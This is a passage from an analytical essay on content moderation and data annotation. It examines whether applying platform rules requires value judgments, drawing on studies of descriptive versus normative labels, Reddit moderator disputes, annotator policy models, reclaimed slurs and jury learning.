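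For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. Twenty people labelled each item in each of two conditions, and nobody worked in both conditions for the same code. In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the code and were not told that their answers would be used to judge violations. The researchers then applied the if-then rule to each participant's answers, counting a violation if the participant had marked any feature as present. In the normative condition, participants read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

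Since each code mentions nothing but its three features, the two methods should logically produce the same labels.

### Fewer violations than the features imply

In all four settings, people who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than the if-then method produced. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The average absolute difference was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets.

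Chance accounts for a good deal of the figures that ignore direction. If an item divides people evenly, two groups of 20 who answer the same question about it will differ by about 12.5 points on average. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because most went the same way, which chance would not produce.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items on which the two conditions differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63% for contentious meals, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to 5% of items when there is no real difference, so the 3.5% for comments is not by itself evidence of a difference. The effect on comments is visible only in the average over all 2,000. It was not concentrated in the contentious comments, since 4.9% of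 the uncontentious ones differed significantly and the share for contentious ones must therefore be below the overall 3.5%.

People who read the code may have answered differently because they knew more about the situation. A dress that shows a lot of skin for an office may not show much for a party. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which participants answered the feature questions after learning what the questions were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The answers still differed from the normative ones. For meals and pets, where the original gap was largest, the added context did not significantly change the descriptive labels. For comments, it raised the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.

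Some other explanations also failed. On a sample of the items, neither the wording of the question (whether an item violated the code or complied with it) nor the order of the judgments (violation or features first) made a significant difference. Differences in the participants' age and gender did not explain the gap either.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against normative labels for new items. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and produced more false positives. On average, using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise (wrong labels) or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching a small language model from descriptive to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%. However,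 results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

### A comment that twelve people call obscene

Suppose the invented platform bans obscene language, and a user writes: "It's bloody disgraceful what this city pays the Veltans." Twelve of 20 annotators say the comment contains obscene language. Another 20 annotators read the rule, and 9 of them say the comment breaks it. Obscene language is the only feature in question.

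The platform labels each comment by majority vote, a common practice. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority rule. With descriptive labels, 60% of annotators found the forbidden feature, so the comment is labeled a violation. With normative labels, only 45% found a violation, so the same comment is labeled permitted speech. A classifier trained on many such comments will learn a different boundary from each set of labels, even though the rule's wording is the same.

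The gap changes the outcome only near the cut-off. If 18 annotators had seen obscenity and 15 a violation, the comment would have counted as a violation either way. A single comment in which 12 see obscenity and 9 see a violation doesn't prove that the two questions produce different judgments, because two groups could easily differ that much by chance. The test Balagopalan and colleagues used would have flagged that comment only if about five or fewer had seen a violation. The share of significantly different items is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions would change.

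### Why people might be more lenient about rules

Participants who judged whether the rule was broken tended to treat a close call as no violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that this is because wrongly calling a skirt short misdescribes it, whereas wrongly finding a violation may harm the person wearing it. Participants may therefore have taken more care to avoid false positives, which would involve a value judgment about how much harm an error does.

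The pattern across the four codes fits this explanation badly. If fear of harming someone caused the leniency, it should be stronger for comments, whose authors could be punished, than for photographs of meals. But the gap was much larger for meals. A defender could answer that wrongly excusing a threatening comment also harms someone, so the harms of the two errors are more evenly balanced for comments. The researchers did not vary what would happen to an item after a violation, so we can't tell from their data whether this defense is right.

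Participants may also have given items the benefit of the doubt without thinking about harm. Many people assume that a judge or referee should penalise only clear offences, and participants may have followed this convention because the task asked them to judge. The convention has a moral rationale, but people can follow it simply as a rule of procedure.

Another candidate is vagueness. Words like "large" and "high" have no fixed cut-off, and the purpose of a rule can affect where people draw the line. *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation* (Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants saw rules, such as a ban on electronic devices in a theatre, and selected the objects that would break them. They chose a torch, a doubtful case of an electronic device, most often after reading that the managers were worried about distracting light.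 Hardly anyone chose a candle, whatever the managers' worry. In general, the stated worry changed participants' choices more for doubtful cases than for clear ones, and for about 72% of objects it changed them very little.

Similarly, a participant who sees only the question "Is this dog large?" may compare a Labrador with other dogs, while one who has read the pet code may compare it with the size of a flat. They apply different standards, but neither has judged anything to be good or bad. If different standards fully explained the gap between their answers, though, telling the first participant about "small indoor spaces" should have closed much of it. For pets, it made no significant difference.

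Part of the gap may arise because the if-then method gives each participant three chances to find a violation. If a participant doubtfully says yes to each feature 10% of the time, and the answers are independent, about 27% of items will get at least one doubtful yes. A participant who answers a single question about the rule has only one chance to make such a mistake. This cannot easily explain the whole gap, because people judging the rule also said yes less often to 11 of the 12 features taken individually. But they marked features to justify a verdict, and anyone who has just said "no violation" has a reason to mark none.

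The layout of the questions also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 annotators the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language for a set of 3,000 tweets, but arranged the questions in five ways. Annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. That difference is about as big as the average gap Balagopalan and colleagues found for comments, and the two conditions in that study also differed in layout.

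Which explanation is right matters for version (b) of the separation claim, which holds that applying a given rule needs no value judgment. If participants were weighing harms, value judgments influenced even their answers about features, since fewer people reported a short skirt, for example, when a violation depended on it. In Hare's two-premise argument, the value would have entered through the factual premise, which is supposed to contain none. If vagueness or layout caused the difference, the results are no evidence against version (b). Even proof that participants weighed harms would show only what influenced their answers, as in the experiments on guide dogs and speed limits, and not that applying the rule required a value judgment.

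American criminal courts have long worried about a similar effect. A jury usually gives only a general verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty". A special verdict would first require jurors to answer a question about each element of the crime. In *Heald v. Mullaney*, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, recalled its earlier warning that such questions could "catechize" a reluctant juror away from acquittal and towards a conviction that seems more logical. It held that a jury "must be permitted to look at more than logic". The court predicted what Balagopalan and colleagues later found, that people find more violations when they decide feature by feature.

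Many people who work in the courts expect the opposite. In *Reaching a Verdict*, Sood (2023) surveyed over 1,600 people, including judges, lawyers and members of the public eligible for jury service. Most of the groups, including defence lawyers, favoured special verdicts and expected them to help defendants. Prosecutors and judges preferred general verdicts on average, but not because they thought special ones would hurt defendants. The survey measured opinions, and Sood lists an experimental test among the next steps. Special verdicts also differ from the if-then method in that jurors know their answers may convict someone.

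### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Another well-known labelling experiment uses almost the same vocabulary for a different contrast. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) recommends that dataset builders choose between two aims. Descriptive annotation records what different annotators believe, which is what a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. In prescriptive annotation, every annotator applies one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A company needs this kind of annotation if it wants a classifier to apply its content policy.

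In one experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third, so asking people to apply criteria raised agreement only when the criteria were detailed.

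| Kind of label | What the annotator answers | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (Röttger and colleagues) | Do I find this hateful? | The annotator |
| Prescriptive (Röttger and colleagues) | Does this meet the written criteria for hate speech? | The guidelines |
| Descriptive (Balagopalan and colleagues) | Does this contain obscene language? | The ordinary meaning of the words, as the annotator understands it |
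| Normative (Balagopalan and colleagues) | Does this break the rule against obscene language? | The rule, as the annotator understands it |

A "descriptive" label in the first sense can express only the annotator's values, while in the second sense it is meant to express none. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's kinds as descriptive in their own sense, because neither asks whether somebody broke a policy. That is right about the wording of the questions, but for prescriptive labels there is little difference between judging that a feature is present and judging that a rule is broken. If "hate speech" names a banned category, an annotator who knows this and marks a post as hate speech has in effect found a violation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for example, annotators labelled tweets using criteria from Twitter's own hateful conduct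 policy.

Röttger and colleagues varied whose standard annotators applied and how fully the guidelines explained it. Balagopalan and colleagues gave everyone equally brief wording and varied whether the answer amounted to a verdict. Nobody seems to have combined the two designs, though the result would be useful to platforms. Guidelines that raise agreement to 94% leave fewer close calls, so they might remove most of the gap between descriptive and normative labels. They would not remove all personal judgment, because, as Röttger and colleagues accept, guidelines inevitably have gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment, and biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit.

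### How far the result carries over

The participants were paid crowd workers in the United States and Canada, recruited between 2020 and 2022. They applied fictional rules, and their answers had no real consequences. A trained reviewer who makes a thousand decisions a day may be more lenient than they were, or much less lenient. Online comments, the setting closest to content moderation, also produced one of the smallest effects. The classifiers belong to an earlier generation, as the image model dates from 2015 and the main text model from 2019.

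There appears to be no direct replication, but the if-then method remains in use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, developed a version at Meta and Rutgers University that needs no annotators. A language model rewrites vague rules until it rates them at least nine out of ten for objectivity. One rewritten rule forbids legs spread at more than 90 degrees. The system then splits each rule into preconditions, uses another model to check whether the image meets each one, and reports a violation only if the image meets them all. With the best model tested, it classified 94.8% of images correctly. *ICM-Assistant* (2024) similarly breaks the word "sexy" into how bare the body is, what the people are doing and where the camera is focused. This is close to the kind of feature that Balagopalan and colleagues considered too difficult to include.

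Models can also overcount features for reasons unrelated to leniency. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports a test in which a language model found "actionable steps" in 73 items, while the reference labels from human raters marked them in 30. If a company banned actionable steps and computed violations from the model's answers, it would find more than twice as many as it would from the human labels.

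Applying real policies also takes more than checking for any one of three features. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube and TikTok into 93 small rules and mapped the relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban. It tested ten models, including some of the leading ones of early 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the best model scored 69.3 at recognising which small rules applied to a case and 64.8 at working out how the rules were related. Human experts scored 91.2 and 86.7. So the "then" part of the if-then method can go wrong even when a model identifies the features correctly, though newer models may do better.

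*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the closest parallel for machines, compares "atomic" and "holistic" instructions for a model that judges whether AI responses are harmful. The holistic instructions produced somewhat more findings of harm, whereas the people in the 2023 experiment found fewer violations when they judged the rule as a whole. The difference between instruction types may not mean much, because rewording an instruction without changing its type moved the rate of harmful findings by 10.8 percentage points on average. Still, a model that judges posts against a policy will not necessarily be as lenient as human annotators.

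### Which labels to train on

If a company trains a classifier to enforce a rule using descriptive labels, the classifier will probably find violations where people applying the same rule would not. Training on normative labels will bring it closer to human judgment, but it will also copy whatever made the annotators lenient. That may include their views about which mistakes matter and, quite possibly, about whom to excuse. Those judgments then affect millions of posts, though no policy team approved them. They may also be hard to remove. *GMP* (2026) benchmarked over 20 language models and found that they struggled to follow changed rules that contradicted the judgments they had learned in training.

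Balagopalan and colleagues prefer normative labels, collected under carefully designed conditions, and want developers to disclose which kind of label they used. They treat the verdicts of people who judged whether a rule was broken as the answers a system should reproduce. A rule-maker could disagree. For example, a landlord may have banned large dogs because caretakers kept making exceptions for friendly ones, and may welcome a system that makes none. Schauer defends entrenched rules on these grounds, and on this view the lenient annotators made the mistake.

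The reply succeeds only if the rule-maker chose the strictness. Participants in the descriptive condition said which dogs looked large to them without knowing how their answers would be used, so they were not deciding how strict the rule should be. A landlord who wants a strict rule can ban dogs over 20 kilograms, but one who bans "large" dogs and trains a classifier on descriptive labels gets whatever cut-off the labellers happened to have in mind. Some rule-makers also use broad words because they expect people to enforce them sensibly, and descriptive labels then produce a harsher rule than they intended.

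Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem. If the landlord required 70% of annotators to call a dog large instead of 50%, there would be fewer violations. But the gap varied from item to item, so a threshold that gives the right number of violations can still pick out the wrong dogs.

A policy team can instead decide in advance how annotators should treat doubt. Lu and colleagues told the experts labeling cases for their benchmark to treat a condition as absent if the evidence for it was ambiguous. Users can read such a rule in the guidelines and object to it. Annotators can also record which guideline each label rests on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If the twelve people who found the comment about Veltan wages obscene could cite no guideline on "bloody", the policy team would know that they had decided for themselves whether the word was obscene, and could settle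 that question before training the classifier.

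## What disagreement among moderators and annotators shows

Moderators who work from the same rules often make different decisions about the same post. This doesn't prove that enforcement involves value judgment, because some of them may have made mistakes, just as two accountants may add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Agreement doesn't rule out value judgment either, since ten reviewers with the same moral outlook may all call a caption degrading, each by judging how people ought to treat one another.

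Version (b) of the separation claim is that applying a given rule needs no value judgment. Disagreement among moderators and annotators counts against it only if people who accept the same facts and agree about what the words mean still have grounds to decide differently. The reasons for a disagreement therefore matter, but records of decisions seldom include them.

### Mistakes, ambiguous wording and different values

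Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement to three sources. They write about annotators who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe, but the same sources apply to posts:

- Mistakes, which they call operational failures. An annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly, for example by judging the user's question when the instructions ask about the AI system's answer.
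- Ambiguous policy. A ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether someone may quote such language in order to teach about it.
- Different values. Annotators disagree about what is harmful.

Suppose three reviewers remove the caption that thanks the Veltans for picking up after everyone. The first clicks the wrong button. The second thinks that "degrades" covers any joke about a nationality. The third understands the rule as the policy team does, but believes that a joke casting Veltans as servants harms them even when a Veltan tells it. The platform records three identical removals. A fourth reviewer who leaves the caption up reaches a different decision from all three, but only his disagreement with the third is clearly about values.

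Each source of disagreement calls for a different remedy. Better training and checks reduce mistakes, and rewriting the policy reduces ambiguity. Training cannot resolve differences in values, so the company has to decide whose view should prevail.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity is hard to tell apart from differences in values, because clarifying a policy often means making a moral choice. Their example is a policy that asks for outputs that "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". One annotator may take "equality" to mean equal treatment and another may take it to mean equal results. They disagree about what a word means, but whoever picks the definition also takes a political side. Not every ambiguity is like this, since the policy team may be able to say what it meant by "nationality" without reconsidering any moral question.

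Companies can also create ambiguity by avoiding a moral choice. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, found that trying to remain impartial can produce ambiguous policies that are hard to apply consistently. A policy team that cannot agree on whether Veltans may joke about themselves might settle on wording that both sides can accept. Its reviewers will then disagree in the same way, and their disagreement will look like the result of poor drafting. Exceptions can lead to similar disagreement, even between language models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that when two models disagreed about whether a post was rude under Bluesky's policy, one more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other more often cited the exceptions to it.

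Detailed guidelines can remove much of the disagreement, as they did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But the guidelines may have answered moral questions that annotators with only a short definition had to answer for themselves. In that case, the people who wrote the guidelines made those value judgments, so the greater agreement doesn't show that the disagreement was only about wording.

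The share of disagreement that comes from mistakes varies a great deal by setting. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed about more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI answers, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Mistakes seem to explain a much larger share of the disagreement on Reddit.

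### Reversed decisions on Reddit

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, where volunteers enforce the rules with the help of bots. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyses five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits. The logs contain almost 4.3 million approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments, made by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. Unlike most labelling experiments, the logs record real decisions by people who knew their communities. The dataset ends in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that language models would not affect the results.

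The researchers define a case as a comment together with every decision about it. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took conflicting actions on it. Their main finding is that moderators dispute about one case in seven, but they describe the underlying figure, 578,251 out of 4,272,178 (13.5%), as a share of actions. Since a disputed case contains at least two actions, that many actions can belong to at most about 289,000 comments, less than 8% of the total.

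Most of these disputes are between a person and a bot. Of the sequences of actions in disputed cases, 87% began with a bot and ended with a human, and only 7.8% began and ended with a human. The researchers also report that 54% of disputed cases involve only humans, which cannot be true of the same set of cases. The 54% is probably the share of actions in disputed cases that humans took. When a bot removes a comment and a person approves it, each takes one action, so humans would account for about half the actions even if bots had started nearly every dispute.

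If that is right, disputes in which a human took both the first and the last action concern at most about 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of those in the logs. Some cases that a bot started also include disputes between humans, as when one moderator restores a comment that the bot removed and a second moderator removes it again. But the headline figure mostly measures how often people correct bots.

The bots mainly removed too much. In disputed cases, 95% of their first actions were removals, while 69% of humans' first actions were approvals. Many of the removals were keyword errors. One community banned discussion of transgender issues, and its filter searched for the letters "tren", so it removed a comment containing "entrenched". Another bot applied a racism filter to a user who had cheerfully called himself a "europoor". A moderator who restores the first comment does not have different values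 from whoever wrote the filter, since that person presumably didn't mean to block "entrenched".

The few disputes between human moderators in the Reddit logs give only a minimum for how often they disagree, and the true level could be far higher. The logs record a disagreement only if somebody checks a decision and changes it, and a moderator usually has little reason to look at a comment that a colleague has already dealt with. The twelve Facebook employees who sorted images without talking to each other disagreed much more often.

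Which rules people dispute is more informative, though only about 594,000 comments had a reason the researchers could interpret. They also excluded comments logged only because a moderator had put a whole conversation under review. Trolling made up nearly 10% of the remaining disputed cases but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputed cases. Brigading is when users of one community join another's discussions en masse to disrupt or manipulate them. Rules about formatting, links and spam caused few disputes.

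This is roughly the pattern to expect if value judgments cause disputes. Anybody can count the characters in a title, but identifying harassment requires deciding how much unwanted attention is too much. Trolling and brigading, however, are also hard to identify because the comment doesn't show the user's intent, as Alipour and colleagues emphasise. Whether someone means to provoke, or arrived as part of an organised group, is a question of fact, and two moderators with identical values can guess differently. Hate speech and harassment fit the values explanation better, although bots' keyword errors affected these categories too.

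Communities also differ in which automated removals they reverse. In political subreddits, bots removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when the writers were describing themselves, and human moderators rarely restored them. The moderators may have wanted a strict ban on insults, or they may not have reviewed the removals.

Who wins a dispute between human moderators may depend on seniority. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human actions, the moderator who reversed a decision had joined the team an average of 51 days before the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but newer moderators may also hesitate to overrule longer-serving ones. Experience probably helps a moderator get a fact right, but in a disagreement about whether a joke is acceptable, the senior moderator's view can prevail even if it isn't the better one.

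This affects the researchers' test of language models, which treated the last action on a comment as the right answer. They gave six models a comment and its community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The test used 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals. Scores run from 0 to 1 and weight the two outcomes equally, so random guessing on a balanced set would score about 0.5.

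| Kind of case | Lowest and highest score among the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot involved | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot involved | 0.38 to 0.51 |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are inherently harder, and that better models may not solve the problem. The models did worst where humans had disagreed with each other, but they did just as badly on bots' decisions that nobody had disputed. Some of those decisions were probably errors that no human noticed. If a bot removed a harmless comment and the comment stayed down, a model that correctly approved it was scored as wrong.

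The models also lacked information that moderators had. One disputed comment reads, in part, "Currently buying in my downtime at work". Moderators removed it, and nobody could work out why from the text and a list of rules. The researchers' separate measure of difficulty has the same limitation because it is based on how much a comment's text helps a trained classifier predict the outcome. Models that could read the whole conversation and the user's history might do much better, as might newer models (the six included GPT-5 Mini and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama). The remaining disagreement would better show how often values are the obstacle.

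All 24 communities had chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. A gardening forum might have fewer disputes about hate speech and more about whether a link is an advertisement.

### Modelling how each annotator decides

Moderation logs record what people decided but mostly not why. Companies could ask annotators to explain every label, but this is expensive, and people are often wrong about how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer each annotator's reasons from the labels, using what they call annotator policy models. Each model has two layers:

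1. A program lists which concepts are present in a text, such as "weaponry" or "drug acquisition". This layer is the same for every annotator.
2. A rule, fitted to one annotator's past labels, turns the list of concepts into a verdict of safe or unsafe.

The rule in the second layer can take two forms. In one, each concept has a weight, and a text counts as unsafe if the weights of the concepts present add up to a set threshold. Suppose one annotator gives "weaponry" a weight of 2 and "instructions" a weight of 1, and sets the threshold at 3. She flags instructions for making a weapon but not a news report that mentions one. A second annotator with the same threshold gives "weaponry" a weight of 3 and flags both. The other form is a list of combinations, such as "unsafe if it mentions weapons and gives instructions, or if it describes evading the police". In both forms, a text is safe by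 default, and adding a concept can never make it safer.

The researchers first tested the method on labels from five language models, and its simple rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the verdicts. They also had GPT-4o produce two sets of labels, treating weapons as safe in one and drugs as safe in the other. The fitted rules correctly showed that the first set relied on drug concepts and the second on weapon concepts. The method can therefore detect large differences in policy.

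Oesterling and colleagues then studied human annotators using DICES, a dataset of conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The version they used contains 350 conversations, and 123 annotators judged the chatbot's response in each. The researchers fitted rules to each annotator's judgments and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some annotators had apparently misunderstood the task, because they marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful and the chatbot answered safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which might encourage the user to continue. The experts had labelled such responses safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first disagreement to a mistake and the other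 two to ambiguity in the policy, which did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

That classification is open to question. Annotators who objected to a change of subject seem to have thought that letting a harmful remark pass is itself harmful. That is a view about harm, so their disagreement with the experts could just as well be about values. To clarify the policy, the developer will have to decide whether these annotators are right. The researchers concede that their method can show what annotators disagree about but not why, so it cannot settle which description is correct.

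Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences in values by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. College-educated annotators objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, but those with no more than a high school education did not. These examples suggest that the groups differ on how firmly a chatbot should correct people, although different beliefs about tea would also explain the second.

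The method depends on keeping facts in the first layer and judgment in the second. Oesterling and colleagues describe the concept labels as "factual and interpretation-free". For example, a label records that a text mentions a weapon, and each annotator's rule determines whether the mention is harmful. Hare similarly analyses words like "tactful" as combining a neutral description with an attitude towards it.

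However, the lists of concepts are not neutral. The general list has 483 entries, including "vehicle features" and "meal types" but also "unacceptability", "poor judgment", "ethical violations" and "offensive content". The 54 concepts for DICES include "torture or extreme cruelty" and "non-violent unethical behavior".

These entries work as neutral topic names only when everyone agrees on what falls under them. A text condemning cruelty and a text recommending it can both count as mentioning cruelty, but a conversation about lying to a dying relative mentions unethical behaviour only if the lie is unethical. For DICES, a small language model made such decisions once for all 123 annotators. If two annotators disagree about whether the lie is wrong, the method can only represent them as giving different weights to something that both consider unethical.

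These evaluative entries also carry much of the weight in the fitted rules. On WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, "offensive content" had the greatest weight in the rules fitted to GPT-4o's labels and in those fitted to the labels of a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. On a dataset about drugs and weapons, the greatest weights went to "weaponry" and "drug consumption methods". So the method separates facts from judgment fairly well for weapons, which people can usually recognise without moral reflection. It works less well for offensiveness, because the layer that is supposed to contain only facts already includes some of the judgment.

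### Who the annotators are

If labels depend partly on values, people with different backgrounds and beliefs should label differently. The research closest to the case of the Veltan cleaner concerns reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves, often to show pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from three communities: Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. Each annotator labelled 100 posts containing a slur that some members of their own community had reclaimed.

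The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not. The assumed identity changed many answers, and for two of the three slurs, annotators tended to be more lenient towards an author from the group. Chance and colleagues compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool that detects toxic comments without taking into account who wrote them. For posts containing the n-word, the tool's scores were closer to the answers annotators gave when they assumed that the author was not Black. The score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by 0.14 on average in that case, and by 0.42 when they assumed that the author was Black.

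The annotators disagreed even though they belonged to the same community. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question for any slur. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a post by a member of the group. A platform that hires Veltans to label jokes about Veltans may learn a good deal that outsiders would miss, but it shouldn't expect them all to give the same label.

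Some of this disagreement was about facts. Two annotators labelled a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because one recognised a reference to the singer Beyoncé and the other thought the post was nonsense. But the annotators still disagreed when the question specified the author's identity, the kind of fact missing from the Veltan guidance, so differences in values are a plausible cause.

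The study provides less evidence about enforcement, because the annotators were not applying a rule. They said what they would want a system to do, which is what a policy team has to decide. Their answers bear on enforcement only if the team leaves that question open by writing "no hate speech" without saying who may use a reclaimed word. The sample was also small and recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, so the researchers do not claim it represents the communities.

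Larger studies find that labels vary with annotators' backgrounds, though often modestly. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for posts about American elections. Annotators' political ideology was associated with their use of the speculation and hate speech labels, at strengths of 0.27 and 0.17 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. Conservatives applied the hate speech label more often and the speculation label less often. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which groupings of annotators help explain polarised labels in several datasets of toxic language, and found that ethnicity did in all but one.

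*Who and What?* (2026) found that, in a large hate speech dataset, 11 of the 15 effects that survived its statistical tests came from features of the text, such as ethnic slurs. No characteristic of the annotators survived on its own, but combinations mattered. Among conservatives, older annotators found posts less offensive than younger ones did, while among liberals, older annotators found them more offensive. An analysis of age alone could miss this because the two differences would tend to cancel out.

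Agreement may also depend on what annotators are looking for. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compares four datasets in which people rated posts on a scale. Annotators were unanimous on 36% of the tweets in a dataset about violence, but on only 2% in a dataset about hate speech. Both datasets had between five and six annotators per tweet. Violence is a more descriptive category than hate speech, which may explain part of the gap. But the tweets were different, and a dataset with many plainly peaceful tweets would also produce a lot of agreement.

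In 2021, Kumar and colleagues published ratings of 107,620 comments by 17,280 people, along with details such as the raters' politics, education and whether they had children. Gordon, Patel and colleagues calculated in *Jury Learning* (2022) that these annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was at least slightly toxic. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues recorded annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), these beliefs included racial attitudes, conservatism and views on free speech. Lai and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* as evidence that how toxic a message seems is correlated with the reader's beliefs and identity.

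A correlation with identity does not prove that values caused the difference, because people from different backgrounds also know different things. Some posts in the reclaimed language study used the f-word in its British sense, a cigarette, and an annotator who doesn't know that usage may report a harmless post. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found stable personal differences even among people deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task that has nothing to do with morals. Annotators' beliefs, particularly about how much offence free speech should permit, are better evidence of value judgment than their demographic group is, because an annotator could give such a belief as a reason for the label.

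Researchers could test version (b) more directly by giving reviewers a real policy and a full account of the facts, and asking them to confirm both before asking for a decision. If the reviewers still disagreed, the researchers could ask for their reasons and see whether rewording the rule led them to agree. None of the studies here did this. Values probably account for some of the disagreement about hate speech and offensiveness, but the evidence doesn't yet provide a reliable estimate of how much.

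### Combining the labels

When annotators disagree, a platform usually has to combine their answers into one label, and how it does so can decide the outcome. Suppose each annotator in group A has a 30% chance of flagging the Veltan caption, and each annotator in group B has an 80% chance. A panel of seven from A and three from B will produce 7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.5 flags on average, or 45%. A panel of five from each will produce 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.5, or 55%. If the platform prohibits the caption when the expected share of flags is above half, it will permit the caption with the first panel and prohibit it with the second, even though each group's flagging rate is the same in both.

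In practice, the platform gets one panel of ten people, and chance plays a large part in its decision. If the annotators decide independently and it takes six votes to remove a post, the first kind of panel removes the caption about 23% of the time and the second kind about 50%. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would reduce the influence of chance, but the outcome would still depend on those proportions.

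The rule against degrading people does not specify which panel is right. A seven-to-three split might match the platform's users, while an even split gives the smaller group more protection. Choosing between them is a value judgment about whose reactions should count. Often nobody chooses deliberately, because the proportions depend on who signed up for the work. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the average group labelling a comment was 74% White.

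Majority voting also treats all three sources of disagreement alike. An annotator who judged the wrong part of a conversation counts as much as one who understood the task and holds an unpopular view. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered unsafe some conversations that the overall majority called safe. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would not learn those objections.

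They suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the rules fitted to the majority. But in their models a rule can only lower a text's safety rating. The combined system would therefore remove anything that matched any group's rule, and could not account for a group's view that something is acceptable. If Veltans enjoyed the caption and outsiders were offended on their behalf, this method would still remove it.

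Jury learning, the system that Gordon and colleagues built, makes the choice of annotators explicit and can move the result in either direction. It works as follows:

1. A model learns from a large set of labels to predict how each individual annotator would rate a comment that nobody has labelled yet.
2. The person running the system allots the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
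3. The program draws 100 juries at random that fit this description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of the 100 averages becomes the verdict, so that one unusual jury has little effect.

A platform can also assign jury seats according to a post's subject, for example by reserving four for women when the post concerns women's rights. The program can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, so a user whose post was removed can see how much the outcome depended on who was judging.

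Jury learning predicts individual annotators' ratings better than an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everyone. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary classifier. The difference was greatest for Black annotators, at 0.65 compared with 1.12. The ordinary classifier predicted their ratings less accurately than those of White annotators, for whom its average error was 0.87.

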